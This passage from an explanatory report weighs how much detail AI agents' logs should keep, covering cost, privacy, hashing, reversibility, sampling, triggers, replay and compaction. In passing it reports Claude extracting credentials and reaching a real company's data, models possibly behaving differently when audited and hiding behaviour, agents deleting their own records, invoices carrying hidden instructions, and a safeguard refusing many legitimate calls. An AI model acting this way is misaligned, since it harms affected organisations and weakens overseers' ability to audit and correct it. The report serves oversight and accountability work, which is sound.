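Software can also save space by merging repeated events, but this does lose information. In Wong and Chen's graphs, 17 openings of the same file can become one link with a count of 17. Their graph of 50,000 events took up almost exactly as much space as one of 10,000, about 9.5 MB, because both involved the same number of distinct files and other items. In the version they tested, the merged links did not list individual events. An investigator could see that a program had opened the supplier register 17 times, and when it first and last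 did so, but not which opening came just before the payment.

### Who reads the record?

An investigator usually reads a provenance graph backwards, from a result to its origins, and a very detailed graph has too many paths to follow. When an agent makes its 200th call, the model may have the results of all 199 earlier calls in its context. If the recorder adds a "used" link for each of them, and does the same at every earlier call, the run will have 19,900 links. Most of these would be accurate but useless to the investigator, because a "used" link does not prove that the call's output depended on the earlier result.

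The number of paths between two calls also grows rapidly with the distance between them. In such a graph, there are 262,144 paths from call 20 back to call 1, so a search that follows every path soon becomes very slow. Surapani and colleagues rate provenance links as the most resource-intensive part of an agent's log to record and query at scale. A dense graph can also tire and mislead people. Wong and Chen point out that a reader who sees a line between a tool and a program will naturally take it as evidence that one caused the other.

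Organisations often have software flag suspicious entries so that people don't have to read everything. When real problems are rare, though, nearly all the flags are false alarms. In the tests that Nian and colleagues cite, Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate, if the city's agents made 200,000 harmless calls a day, Aegis would raise 2,400 false alarms. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take 80 hours of work every day.

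Anthropic's search shows the same difficulty on a larger scale. A person who spent one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts left after the first pass would need about 85 years of full-time work. One minute is optimistic, since Anthropic says the runs in the four incidents each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. AI readers such as Claude can search records that no human team could read, but they can be misled too, as the Mythos 5 incident showed.

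Anthropic also acknowledges that it and its partner could both have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. More detailed logging would not have fixed that. It's less clear how much detail is too much for a reviewer. Wong and Chen, for example, did not measure whether their graphs help people find faults.

### Detailed records collect secrets

A tool call's arguments and results contain whatever the agent was working with, and a full record keeps a copy. When the city's agent searches the mailbox for the paving invoice, the results may include a resident's complaint or an employee's sick note. Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete log can hold the task, the model's reasoning, retrieved personal data and details of access credentials, which makes it a valuable target for attackers. Operating-system-level recording has the same problem. *When Does Execution Provenance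 Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) notes that such traces can contain commands and credentials, and that letting an agent search its own exact history can make leaks worse.

Sensitive content also makes a record harder to share with the outsiders who might check it. In the most damaging incident Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic said it would publish one lightly redacted transcript, from the PyPI incident, but could not yet release others because it had to protect the affected organisations.

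In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts how much personal data an organisation may keep. Its data minimisation principle requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for a stated purpose. Its storage limitation principle lets an organisation keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires. The city could justify keeping a bank statement used to refuse a benefit until the resident can no longer appeal. It would struggle much more to justify keeping a copy of every unrelated email the agent opened.

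This conflicts directly with the best argument for full recording, because "nobody knows which fact will matter" isn't a specific purpose, even if it's true. The GDPR doesn't forbid detailed logs, and security or accountability can be a legitimate reason for keeping them, but the city would still have to explain how each category of personal data serves that reason. People also have a right to see the data held about them, so a resident's request could oblige the city to search its agent logs as well as her case file.

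Wang and colleagues observe that data minimisation can weaken protection against tampering, since a verifier may need the deleted material. They suggest that it may be enough to protect the record's structure (its items, links and order) without disclosing its content. A verifier could then detect a missing or reordered step without reading private details such as bank statements.

### Hashes in place of content

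One way to do this is to keep a hash of each piece of content in the record and store the content elsewhere, or not at all. If the resident later produces a bank statement, the city can hash it and check whether it is the file the agent read. The match has to be exact, so a new scan of the same page would fail. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* describes a log that stores a hash of each call's arguments, and its checks caught changes to those hashes.

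A hash is useful only to someone who has the original. An auditor who finds only the hash of a payment's amount can't tell whether the payment exceeded €10,000, and so can't check it against the approval rule. The city could avoid this by keeping a readable copy of the few facts its rules refer to and hashing the surrounding documents.

Short or predictable values have the opposite weakness. Although a hash can't be reversed directly, an outsider can guess the value by hashing a list of possibilities and looking for a match. If the hidden value is "approve" or "refuse", two attempts are enough. A computer that calculates 10 million hashes a second could try all 10 million amounts between one cent and €100,000 in one second, and every ten-digit account number at a known bank in less than 17 minutes. Even without guessing, an outsider can tell from matching hashes that two records contain the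 same value, and so that two payments went to the same account.

The usual defence against guessing is to mix a secret key or a long random number into each hash. Anyone guessing a value then needs the secret too, but so does an auditor who wants to check one. If the city uses a different random number for each record and keeps it outside the hash chain, it can delete the number along with the content. The chain stays intact, and guessing the content from the remaining hash is no longer practical. A plain hash of an account number protects much less, and under the GDPR it generally still counts as personal data if someone can link it to a person.

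### Where economising pays

The city would save almost nothing by dropping the amount, the account number or the officer's approval from its payment records. These fields add a few dozen bytes and no noticeable delay, and they cover what an accountant is most likely to ask about. For long runs, the city can cut storage a hundredfold without losing any information by saving only what each step adds. Recording operating system activity adds enough overhead that the city should do it only for a particular reason, such as an agent that runs scripts on the payments server.

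More detailed records take longer to read and expose more information, and cheaper hardware won't fix either problem. Both come mostly from bulky content such as search results, attachments and whole documents, so the city should record less of it. Passwords should never be recorded. Other content might help answer an unforeseen question, which justifies delaying its deletion but not keeping everything indefinitely.

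## How should risk and reversibility set the level of detail?

A city that decides to record less bulky content still has to choose which content to keep, and for which actions. A simple rule is to compare what each extra fact would save with what it would cost:

```
add the detail if  p × L > c

p = the chance that somebody will need the detail
L = the loss that the detail would then avoid
c = its cost, including storage, privacy and readers' time
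```

Suppose, with invented figures, that extra detail costs an organisation $0.002 per action.

| | Editing a draft | Making a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that somebody needs the detail | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Loss it would then avoid | $20 | $5,000 |
| Expected benefit | $0.0002 | $0.50 |
| Cost | $0.002 | $0.002 |

The detail about the payment is worth 250 times its cost, but the detail about the draft is worth only a tenth of its cost. Over a million draft edits, the organisation would spend $2,000 to avoid an expected loss of $200.

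L covers only the loss that somebody with the record could still prevent or recover, so it is usually smaller than the amount at stake. If a fraudster has already withdrawn the city's €48,200, even a perfect log won't bring it back. L should also include other people's losses. When the city wrongly refuses housing benefit, the resident bears most of the loss, and a city that counted only its own legal bills would record too little. The rule applies only to detail that the law leaves optional.

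### Why "less reversible, so log more" is too simple

Canada's impact levels for automated government decisions depend partly on how reversible the effects are. It seems natural to treat records similarly and log an action in more detail the harder it is to reverse. Since a record can't restore an irreversible loss, its value in those cases has to come from its other uses.

Provenance details are often most valuable for checking an action before it happens. Software can compare the contractor's account number with the supplier register and stop the payment if they differ. It has to fetch both numbers anyway, so recording them adds almost no work. If the payment still goes wrong, the officer's recorded approval helps establish who was responsible, and the forged invoice supports an insurance claim.

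Detailed records can also help prevent an error from being repeated. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, recommends linking each outside effect to the records that justified it. If the city found a forged entry in its supplier register, it could use these links to find every payment that relied on the entry and stop any that had not yet gone out.

A reversible action needs a different kind of detail. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a timeout setting from 30 to 60. Afterwards the system contains only the 60, and a log of the agent, time, reason and approval would not be enough to restore the old setting. Restoring it requires the before-state, a saved copy of what the action was about to change. In this example, the before-state is the number 30 and the fact that the setting already existed, because if the agent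 had created the setting, undoing the change would mean deleting it.

The stakes also vary independently of reversibility. An agent can't unsend a routine meeting reminder, but hardly anyone will need to investigate one. A deleted login check is easy to restore, but an intruder may have got in while it was missing, so the city would want a detailed record of who deleted it and when.

### Kinds of reversibility

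*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agents' actions into four classes, adapted from older work on database transactions. The right-hand column below applies the reasoning above to each class.

| Class | Example from Zhai and colleagues | Most useful detail |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the world | Reading a file | What the agent read, if a later action relied on it |
| Reversible | Creating a file, which the agent can delete | The before-state |
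| Compensable | Booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee | The booking reference, the fee and the deadline |
| Irreversible | Settling a financial transaction | The approval, and the facts needed for a check beforehand |

Compensation repairs the damage to an acceptable degree without fully restoring the previous state. Zhai and colleagues point out that once an agent has wrongly taken a compensable action, no improvement in the model can remove the burden of compensating for it. This follows from their definitions, but it is a good reason to put effort into checks before the action.

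Classifications differ on which actions count as reversible. Zhai and colleagues treat an email as compensable because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, treat deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message, because recipients may already have read it. The stricter view seems right for an email that contains a resident's bank statement. Waghmare and Sufi also have a separate class for actions that are hard to recover from, such as changes to access rights, because recovery may need a person or an outside process.

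According to Waghmare and Sufi, exact restoration requires that the earlier state was saved in full, that whoever is undoing the action already has the authority to write that state back, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the changed version. They note that an audit log may meet only the first requirement.

### Can anyone undo it in time?

A reversible action may become irreversible by the time anybody notices the mistake. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false police tip. If the city took as long to notice a wrong entry in its supplier register, and deleted before-states after 30 days, it would no longer have the original entry to restore. The city should keep before-states for at least as long as it usually takes to notice mistakes. Delay matters even more for payments, because a bank may be able to recover money only until the recipient withdraws it. Detail that triggers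 an alert within an hour could be much more useful than the same detail in a log that somebody reads a month later.

Later edits by other people can also make an agent's action harder to undo. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a file after somebody else had edited a different paragraph. Restoring the whole file from a saved copy erased the other person's work in all four test files. A more cautious method restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, so it left the agent's mistake in place. Merging the versions removed the agent's edit and preserved the later work, but when both edits affected the same line, a person had to decide what to do. To use either of the safer methods, the city would have to record the file's contents both before and after the agent's edit.

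A tool's name is a poor guide to whether its effects are reversible. In tests, Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened browser tabs containing unsaved text. Text in a simple web form came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three. The tests show that "close tab" can't have a single reversibility rating, though they don't isolate the effect of the browser because the browsers ran under different conditions.

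### Systems built around undo

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed that people should often judge an agent's action by its result, and undo it if necessary, instead of approving it in advance. The accompanying software, also called GoEX, could undo a database change in two ways. With reversal, a language model wrote a second command to cancel the first. With versioning, the database kept the change provisional until the user confirmed it. Reversal let other users keep working but could fail, while versioning guaranteed a return to the earlier state but slowed the system more. For actions that could not be undone, GoEX limited the possible damage by restricting what the agent could access.

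Undoing an action often requires knowing its parameters. Patil and colleagues note that in Slack, "delete a message" does not fully reverse "send a message", because the reversal may also require the number of messages to delete.

Later systems save more of what an agent might change. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent that logs the content of each file before changing it. This log misses changes made by commands the agent runs, so OpenDev also takes snapshots of the project. Restoring files may still not be enough. *DeltaBox* (2026) notes that a program running during the rollback may hold file contents in memory that no longer exist on disk.

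*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves files and running programs together and extends undo to outside services. When an agent changes a database, the software saves the original rows in the same transaction. For outside services that can't take snapshots, it records actions that would compensate for the change. In tests on system and database administration, this added 1% to 3% to the time taken. With so little added time, before-states easily pass the decision rule for most changes to valuable data. They are still uncommon, however. *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed.

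Effects outside the organisation are harder to undo, so *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds outgoing messages and requests in a queue until software has checked the task as a whole. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) goes further and blocks actions that seem too hard to reverse. It looks for a way to undo each proposed call, scores each step of the undo from 0 to 1, and takes the lowest score as the score for the whole sequence. If that score is below 0.80, it refuses the call.

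This protection made many agents worse at their tasks. Kang and colleagues tested six models in three areas of customer service, and average task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations. One of the stronger models fell from 0.383 to 0.173 on retail tasks. The scores don't measure how much harm the refusals prevented, but an agent that pays suppliers can't refuse every irreversible action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) instead requires explicit authorisation for actions that nobody can compensate for. That rule would suit the city better.

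### How many agent actions are irreversible?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' software had made through Anthropic's public API, using the instructions and conversation around each call.

This is a rough estimate. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from inspecting the data by hand, although they validated Claude's classifications against internal data where they could. Claude classified each call in isolation and could not reliably distinguish real actions from tests. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, and sampling by call gives extra weight to long coding sessions with many file edits, which probably lowers the share. The figures date from late 2025 and early 2026,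 and Anthropic expected agents to spread into higher-stakes areas.

By contrast, Waghmare and Sufi rated 115 of 536 agent tools (21.5%) as irreversible in their draft register. They counted available tools, not how often agents used them, so the two figures are compatible.

If the city's agents made 200,000 calls a day and 0.8% were irreversible, that would be 1,600 irreversible calls. Recording extra detail for all of them, at $0.002 each, would cost $3.20 a day. Having a person spend two minutes checking each one in advance would take 53 hours a day. The city could afford to record every irreversible action in detail, but would have to reserve human approval for the ones with the highest stakes.

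### Quasi-option value

Choosing not to record a fact can itself be irreversible, because much of what happens during a run cannot be reconstructed later. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) analysed a similar decision, whether to develop land permanently before knowing its future value. They introduced quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

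Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, presents a simple model with two periods, which also works for the choice between keeping and deleting a document:

```
option value = E[max(keep, delete)] - max(E[keep], E[delete])
```

E is the expected value. In the term before the minus sign, the city decides after learning whether it needs the document, and in the term after it, the city decides now. Suppose a resident has a 1% chance of appealing, and the document is worth €500 to the city if she does. If she doesn't, keeping the document long term costs €6 in storage and privacy risk.

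```
decide now:    keep     0.01 × €500 - 0.99 × €6 = -€0.94
               delete                              €0.00
decide later:           0.01 × €500 + 0.99 × €0 =  €5.00

option value = €5.00 - €0.00 = €5.00
```

If the city has to decide now, it should delete the document. If it can wait until the appeal period ends, it should keep the document until then, as long as this costs less than €5.

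Fisher notes that waiting has value only if the decision-maker expects to learn something and can still act on it. A retention period should therefore end when the city expects to know whether it needs the material. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's view that irreversibility changes the benefits, which still have to be weighed against the costs. Keeping a document can also cause irreversible harm, since nobody can take back a bank statement that a thief has copied, and that risk has to be counted against waiting.

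Fisher and Hanemann also discuss cases where making one of the choices produces the information. This strengthens the case for keeping agent logs, because people sometimes learn they need a log only by reading it, as Anthropic did with the January intrusion.

### Random audits and deterrence

A record can also prevent losses if people behave better because somebody might check it. *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (Becker, 1968) models offenders as weighing their gain against the chance and size of a penalty. Suppose a company that runs agents for the city could save €1,000 a month by skipping the required tests. If the city audits one month in twenty, chosen at random, and the penalty is €30,000, the expected penalty is €1,500 for each month of skipped tests. A company that cares only about its average profit would therefore do the tests, even though most months are not audited.

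Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) analyses contracts in which one party knows the outcome and a second party has to pay to verify it. In his basic model, the second party verifies only reports that would reduce what the first party owes. Townsend also showed that verifying at random can cost even less. The city could similarly check claims that benefit whoever makes them, such as an invoice above the agreed price, and sample the rest.

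Random audits mainly save time spent reading records. If the city chooses which runs to audit after they finish, it needs detailed records of all of them. It could instead record a random 5% in detail, which would still deter a company that couldn't predict which runs would be recorded. But it would then lack detailed records for about 95% of the runs that later caused trouble.

Deterrence applies much more clearly to the people who deploy agents than to the agents themselves. An agent doesn't pay fines, and one that miscopies an account number isn't weighing the chance of being caught. A developer can retrain a model after an audit finds a fault, but that correction doesn't depend on the model fearing a penalty. Some models might behave differently if they expected an audit, but they might also learn to hide their behaviour, so the city shouldn't rely on audits to deter them. Random audits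 of agents are still useful because they give a fair estimate of how often faults occur.

To deter deployers, the record has to cover their decisions, such as who raised a spending limit, switched off an approval or skipped a test. People make these decisions far less often than agents make tool calls, so recording them in full adds little overhead. Surapani and colleagues similarly want every consequential action to be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated, and open to challenge afterwards.

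### What if the city misjudges the risk?

The decision rule depends on estimates made before anyone knows how an action will turn out. When Sufi reviewed the draft reversibility ratings for 148 tools, he agreed with only 75, rating 67 tools as harder to reverse and 6 as easier. He approved most of his ratings in batches from an AI's suggestions, so this doesn't measure how often independent experts would disagree, but it suggests that the classes leave a lot of room for interpretation. When Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints that makers attach to their tools into the same classes, the results also differed from the draft ratings, for 118 of 481 tools.

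The best reply is that omitting needed detail can cost far more than recording unnecessary detail. With the invented figures above, unnecessary detail about a draft edit wastes $0.0018, while omitting detail about a payment loses $0.498 on average. The city should therefore record the detail for an unfamiliar action if there is at least a 1 in 278 chance that it is as risky as the payment rather than the edit. It could also keep a basic record of every action, treat unknown tools as irreversible, as Waghmare and Sufi do, and record more detail during a run if warning signs appear.

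This reply is much weaker for whole documents full of personal data. If keeping such a document cost $1, the detail would not be worth recording even for the payment.

### Small actions that add up or fail together

A rule applied to each action separately can miss harm that several actions cause together. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that reads system logs containing a secret access key, summarises them and sends the summary to co-workers. Each step looks reasonable, but together they can leak the key. In 45 risky workflows the researchers assembled, defences modelled on existing ones stopped 14 violations before they took effect, while Cordon, which checks the whole task, stopped all 45. The test shows what a call-by-call check can miss, but not how common such workflows are. Surapani and colleagues list limits on combined actions as one of the main unsolved problems in authorising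 agents.

A single fault can also affect many small actions. Suppose a faulty model update has a 1% chance each year of damaging 100,000 of an organisation's million draft edits, and extra detail would avoid a $20 loss on each damaged edit. The expected benefit is 0.01 × 100,000 × $20 = $20,000, ten times the $2,000 cost. If the earlier estimate of 1 in 100,000 counted only isolated mistakes, it would be far too low.

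The rule can handle both problems if the organisation applies it to whole tasks and shared causes as well as to single actions. The record should link steps so that reviewers can catch the leaked key, and include the model's version so that they can trace the faulty update. The software can record the version once per run. The organisation could also keep full detail for a random 1% of edits. This would cost $20 a year and capture about 1,000 of the damaged edits, which should be enough to diagnose the fault, but restoring all 100,000 drafts would require a before-state for each one.

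### What if the probabilities are guesses?

Nobody can reliably tell a 1 in 10,000 chance from a 1 in 30,000 chance by intuition, but the decision often doesn't require that much precision. Dividing the cost of the detail by the loss it would avoid gives the break-even probability, below which the detail isn't worth recording. For the payment, this is $0.002 / $5,000, or 1 in 2.5 million, so the detail would be worth recording even if the true chance were 200 times lower than the estimate. For the draft edit, it is 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the estimated chance. A guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so the organisation should collect evidence before dropping the detail.

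An organisation can use past experience to decide whether draft edits need the extra detail. If 30,000 edits pass without a single case in which the detail would have helped, it can be about 95% confident that the chance of such a case is below 1 in 10,000 per edit, provided the cases are independent. It should count only edits old enough for any problem to have surfaced. For payments, the same confidence would require 7.5 million without such a case. A city that makes a few thousand payments a year will never have enough history to justify dropping the detail on this basis.

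## How can a system change the level of detail while it runs?

A recorder can set the level of detail before a run starts, raise it when something goes wrong, or lower it months later. Waiting longer to choose the level makes it easier to predict which details people will need, but requires storing more in the meantime.

### Fixed filters

In the simplest method, an administrator lists in advance what the software should record. CamFlow, one of the recorders that lost most events in the August 2026 benchmark, has worked this way from the start. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues, 2017) describes the settings of its capture policy.

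| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| track | Records what flows into and out of a chosen file or program |
| propagate | Also follows anything that receives information from it, and so on down the line |
| opaque | Ignores a file or program completely |
| node and relation filters | Leave out a kind of item, such as folders, or a kind of event, such as permission checks |

Leaving out folders and permission checks cut the record of a web page download by 20%, from 12.45 to 9.98 kB. The researchers expect far larger savings when only a few programs matter. In a simulation of an email server, recording everything added 11% to the running time, and selective mode added 6%. That 6% came from preparing for capture and checking the policy, so filtering reduces running time less than it reduces storage.

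Pasquier and colleagues warn that a filtered record is not guaranteed to be complete. A record needs every flow into the data to show where the data came from, and every flow out to show where it went. The propagate setting follows information forwards, so it is better suited to showing where data went. If the city tracked its supplier register this way, it would learn which payments used the register. It could still miss a forged invoice that the agent read before opening the register, because CamFlow would not yet have been tracking the agent.

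More recent systems also log less by dropping repeats. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025) describes a filter inside the Linux kernel that removes duplicates within one second, before the software signs the log. *ProHunter* (2026) keeps only the first message sent or received on a network connection in each five-minute window. If an agent sent a server a greeting and, three minutes later, a resident's bank statement, such a filter could omit the second message from the log. The city shouldn't drop repeats from its payment records, since two identical payments may be the error it is looking for.

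Filters also make gaps in a record harder to interpret. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording the format's version, since a field that seems missing may have been stored differently in an older format. It also recommends distinguishing evidence withheld under a policy from evidence the system never captured. The city should therefore save the version of its capture policy with each run.

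### Sampling

Sampling chooses at random which requests to trace. The modern practice goes back to Dapper, Google's internal tracing system, whose first production version traced about one request in 1,024. Tracing every request increased the response time of a web search cluster by 16%, while tracing fewer than one in 16 had an effect too small to measure. Google could do without the other records because a fault that appears once on a busy service will usually appear thousands of times. But a city may pay a particular fraudster only once, and sampling at a low rate would probably miss that payment.

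It matters a great deal whether the software samples steps or whole runs. Suppose that explaining a wrong payment takes five steps, from the emailed invoice to the bank's confirmation. Both methods below store about a tenth of the data:

```
sample each step at 10%:   0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 100,000
sample whole runs at 10%:                                1 in 10
```

To avoid recording only part of a run, the software can decide at the start whether to record it and pass that decision to every tool and sub-agent. Alternatively, each machine can hash the run's identifier and record the run if the result falls in the lowest tenth of possible values, so that all machines reach the same decision independently. If the city also wants sampling to deter careless contractors, it should mix a secret key into the hash. Otherwise, a contractor who knows the identifiers could work out which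 runs the city will record.

Even whole-run sampling is poor at catching rare harm. If 100 of a million runs are harmful, the chance that a 1% sample misses all of them is

```
0.99^100 ≈ 0.37
```

On average, the sample includes one harmful run. Sampling 3% would reduce the chance of missing all 100 harmful runs to about 5%, but the city would still lack full records of about 97 of them.

Sampling is much better for estimating how common a fault is. Three faulty runs in a 1% sample suggest about 300 overall, though the true number could plausibly be between 60 and 880. If the city samples draft edits at 1% and records every payment, it has to count each sampled edit as 100 edits and each payment as one. The record must therefore include the sampling rate, as Dapper's did.

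### Saving full detail after a trigger

A recorder can do better than chance if it keeps full detail in a temporary buffer and decides what to save once it has seen how the run went. Certain events act as triggers, and the organisation's policy has to say who may change them. For the city, the procedure might be:

At every step, the system writes the basic facts (tool, time, amount, account number and approval) to permanent storage, and the full detail (documents, model inputs and outputs) to a buffer. If the step is an error, a refusal, a payment above €10,000, or a person overriding the agent, the system marks the run "keep".

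when a run is marked "keep":
    tell every machine that worked on it
    copy its detail from their buffers to permanent storage
    save its remaining steps in full

once a day:
    delete buffered detail older than 14 days
    unless its run is marked "keep"
```

*The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes Hindsight, a system of this kind for large websites. One request may leave records on many machines, so each machine keeps its own records and the address of the machine the request came from. When a trigger fires, a coordinator follows these addresses and collects the records before the machines overwrite them.

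The researchers tested Hindsight on a simulated service with 93 components, modelled on data from Alibaba. They labelled a random 1% of requests as problems when the requests finished, then counted how many of those each method had captured in full.

| Method | Problem requests captured |
|---|---|
| Choose 1% of requests at the start | About 1% |
| Send all records to a central collector and choose there | About 100% at 1,000 requests a second, 71% at 2,000, 28% at 3,000 |
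| Hindsight | 99% to 100% at every load tested |

Hindsight reduced the service's maximum throughput by less than 3.5%. However, the test program fired the trigger itself for each labelled request, so the test showed that the system can collect the right records in time but did not show whether triggers can recognise harm.

The trigger may also fire on a run that didn't cause the problem. In another test, ten slow requests blocked a queue, and the trigger fired on a request waiting behind them. Hindsight had been set to save the ten preceding requests too, so it captured the cause of the delay. The city could similarly save recent runs that changed the same supplier's entry, in case one of them introduced a wrong account number that a later run used for a payment.

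A badly chosen trigger can overload the system by firing too often. Zhang and colleagues added a faulty trigger to Hindsight that fired on half of all requests. Hindsight still captured nearly all the requests selected by two rarer triggers because it gave each trigger its own share of capacity. An agent stuck in a loop of errors could cause the same kind of overload.

### When the buffer has already been cleared

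Triggers fail when harm produces no immediate symptom. Suppose the agent pays an €8,000 invoice that turns out to be forged:

| Day | What happens | What the city still has |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every call succeeds, and no trigger fires | Basic facts and full detail |
| 14 | The software clears the buffer | Basic facts |
| 40 | The real contractor asks for its money | The amount and account number, but not the invoice or the model's output |

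Zhang and colleagues measured the same failure over a few seconds. With a 100 MB buffer on each machine, Hindsight captured more than 90% of the chosen requests when the trigger was delayed by up to 3 seconds, but less than 20% when it was delayed by 6.4 seconds. They estimate that a 1 GB buffer would keep data for about a minute.

An agent's buffer can last much longer because agents generate data far more slowly. If the city saves only what each step adds, 1,000 runs a day take up about 0.2 GB, so 1 GB lasts five days. Even covering a delay as long as the 72 days before Anthropic discovered the false police tip would take less than 15 GB. The main limit on the city's buffer is privacy, because the buffer holds residents' documents.

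The city should also write the important facts about a payment to permanent storage before sending it, instead of relying on a trigger to save them afterwards. A crash could wipe a buffer held only in memory, and an agent with administrator rights could delete one on its own machine.

### Replay

Replay can recover details that nobody chose to record. The recorder stores everything the software can't recompute, such as the invoice, the model's replies, the time and the officer's answer. Later, an engineer runs the same version of the software and supplies the stored inputs at the points where it needs them. The engineer can then watch the software extract the account number and fill in the payment order, even though the log contains neither step.

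This saves less storage for an AI agent than for ordinary software, because documents and model replies make up most of the record and have to stay in it. Dropping the replies and asking the model again would save more, but there are several reasons why the model may answer differently:

- The provider may have changed the model. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) notes that a requested model name may not refer to a stable underlying model, so its recorder saves both the requested name and the name the provider reports.
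- Models usually choose words partly at random. If each token had a 99% chance of coming out the same as before, a 500-token reply would match completely only 0.7% of the time (0.99^500).
- The tools may return something new. Somebody may have corrected the supplier register since the payment, for example.

Rerunning the tools can also be dangerous, since a repeated call to the bank could pay the contractor twice. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) concludes that rerunning an agent is a new experiment, not a reproduction.

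Recent recorders therefore store the replies and tool results. *Pollard* gives each step an identifier computed from its input, its type, the attempt number and the previous step's identifier. In strict replay, it returns the stored result if the identifier matches and the result is intact. Otherwise, it stops without calling the tool. It made no outside calls in 155 checks of this mode. It can't detect calls that bypass it, and an old result doesn't show what has changed in the outside world. Recording can also fail after a call has taken effect. If a bank accepts a payment but the database fails before saving the result, Pollard can't determine whether it is safe to repeat the call.

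NovaFabric saves each run as a folder of files and captures what the agent sent over the network, which may differ from what the agent's own software reported. Its "mocked" replay stops at any mismatch. During the original run, however, the agent continues after a recorder error, leaving a gap in its record. That is reasonable for editing drafts, but the city would probably prefer a payment to wait. Seyedkazemi Ardebili has not yet evaluated the current version's replay of tool results.

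Stored replies can't show what the agent would have done with a different invoice. Changing the invoice changes the identifier of every later step that depends on it, so strict replay stops there. Pollard's hybrid mode can use stored results up to that point and run the remaining steps live, which is closer to what Anthropic did with its transcripts. The city would have to connect such a test to a dummy bank, and it could learn about the original payment only if the same model were still available. Contracts can also be an obstacle. *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that some model providers may forbid customers to log raw reasoning.

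For inputs that are too large or sensitive to copy, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests storing a restricted snapshot, a reference based on the content's hash, or the exact query and the identities of the items it returned. For a mailbox search, the city could store the search terms and the identifiers of the 40 emails it found. If someone later deletes one of those emails, the record will show that the agent received it but not what it contained.

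### Which links must a summary keep?

When a system replaces old records with a summary, it needs to preserve the order in which information moved. Suppose one agent handles two tasks:

```
10:01  invoice          -> agent
10:03  agent            -> payment order
10:05  resident's email -> agent
10:07  agent            -> draft reply
```

A summary that merged these into "the agent read an invoice and an email, and wrote a payment order and a reply" would suggest that the email could have influenced the payment. It couldn't have, because it arrived two minutes later. Hossain, Wang and colleagues, in *Dependence-Preserving Data Compaction for Scalable Forensic Analysis*, avoid this by splitting a program into versions when it takes in new information:

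```
invoice          -> agent, version 1
agent, version 1 -> payment order
agent, version 1 -> agent, version 2
resident's email -> agent, version 2
agent, version 2 -> draft reply
```

The summary no longer needs a time on every link, but an investigator can still see that the invoice could have influenced both documents, while the email could have influenced only the reply. One item can have influenced another only if a path of events leads from the first to the second without going backwards in time. A good summary preserves these paths, so an investigator can follow them backwards from a wrong payment to its source, then forwards from the source to other payments it may have affected.

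The same idea makes an agent's record much smaller. In the earlier run of 200 calls, linking each call to every previous one took 19,900 links. Linking each call only to the one before it takes 199 and preserves the same possible paths. Neither version shows where an account number came from, so the summary should also keep any specific links the software observed, such as "this account number came from this invoice".

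### How much evidence do summaries lose?

*High Fidelity Data Reduction for Big Data Security Dependency Analyses* describes an older, more cautious method that merges repeated events only when nothing relevant happened between them. If a program writes to a file twice without reading anything in between, the second write adds no new source of influence, though the two writes may have contained different text.

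Hossain and colleagues cut the number of events by an average factor of 7 while preserving all paths in both directions. When they preserved only the paths needed to trace an attack to its source and then find its effects, the average factor rose to 9.2. Their version of the cautious method cut events by a factor of only 1.8.

Michael, Mink and colleagues (2020), in *On the Forensic Validity of Approximated Audit Logs*, found that the methods that shrink logs more can also discard evidence of attacks. They recorded six attacks, marked the log entries connected with each, and checked which of those entries each method kept. The cautious method kept all of them but removed only 23% of a separate, larger log. Hossain and colleagues' two methods removed 85% and 91% of that larger log, but kept only 7% to 17% of the attack-related entries in the two worst cases.

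These results are compatible, because a path can remain in the record even when most of the events along it are missing. Such a summary might be enough for the city to trace a payment to a forged invoice, but not to find the step where the agent ignored a warning.

Michael and colleagues also tested their own method, which learns a program's normal file activity and summarises only that. It kept all the entries that distinguished the attacks from normal activity and removed 42% to 65% of two larger logs. However, an intruder who knew what counted as normal could hide some file activity, and an agent that does a different task each day may have no normal pattern to learn.

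Methods designed for ordinary software can discard records that matter for an AI agent. *DEHYDRATOR* (2025) describes a method that drops events involving files that programs read but never change, on the grounds that these events don't help to trace causes. For an agent, such a file could be the policy document it misread or an invoice containing hidden instructions.

### Thinning records with age

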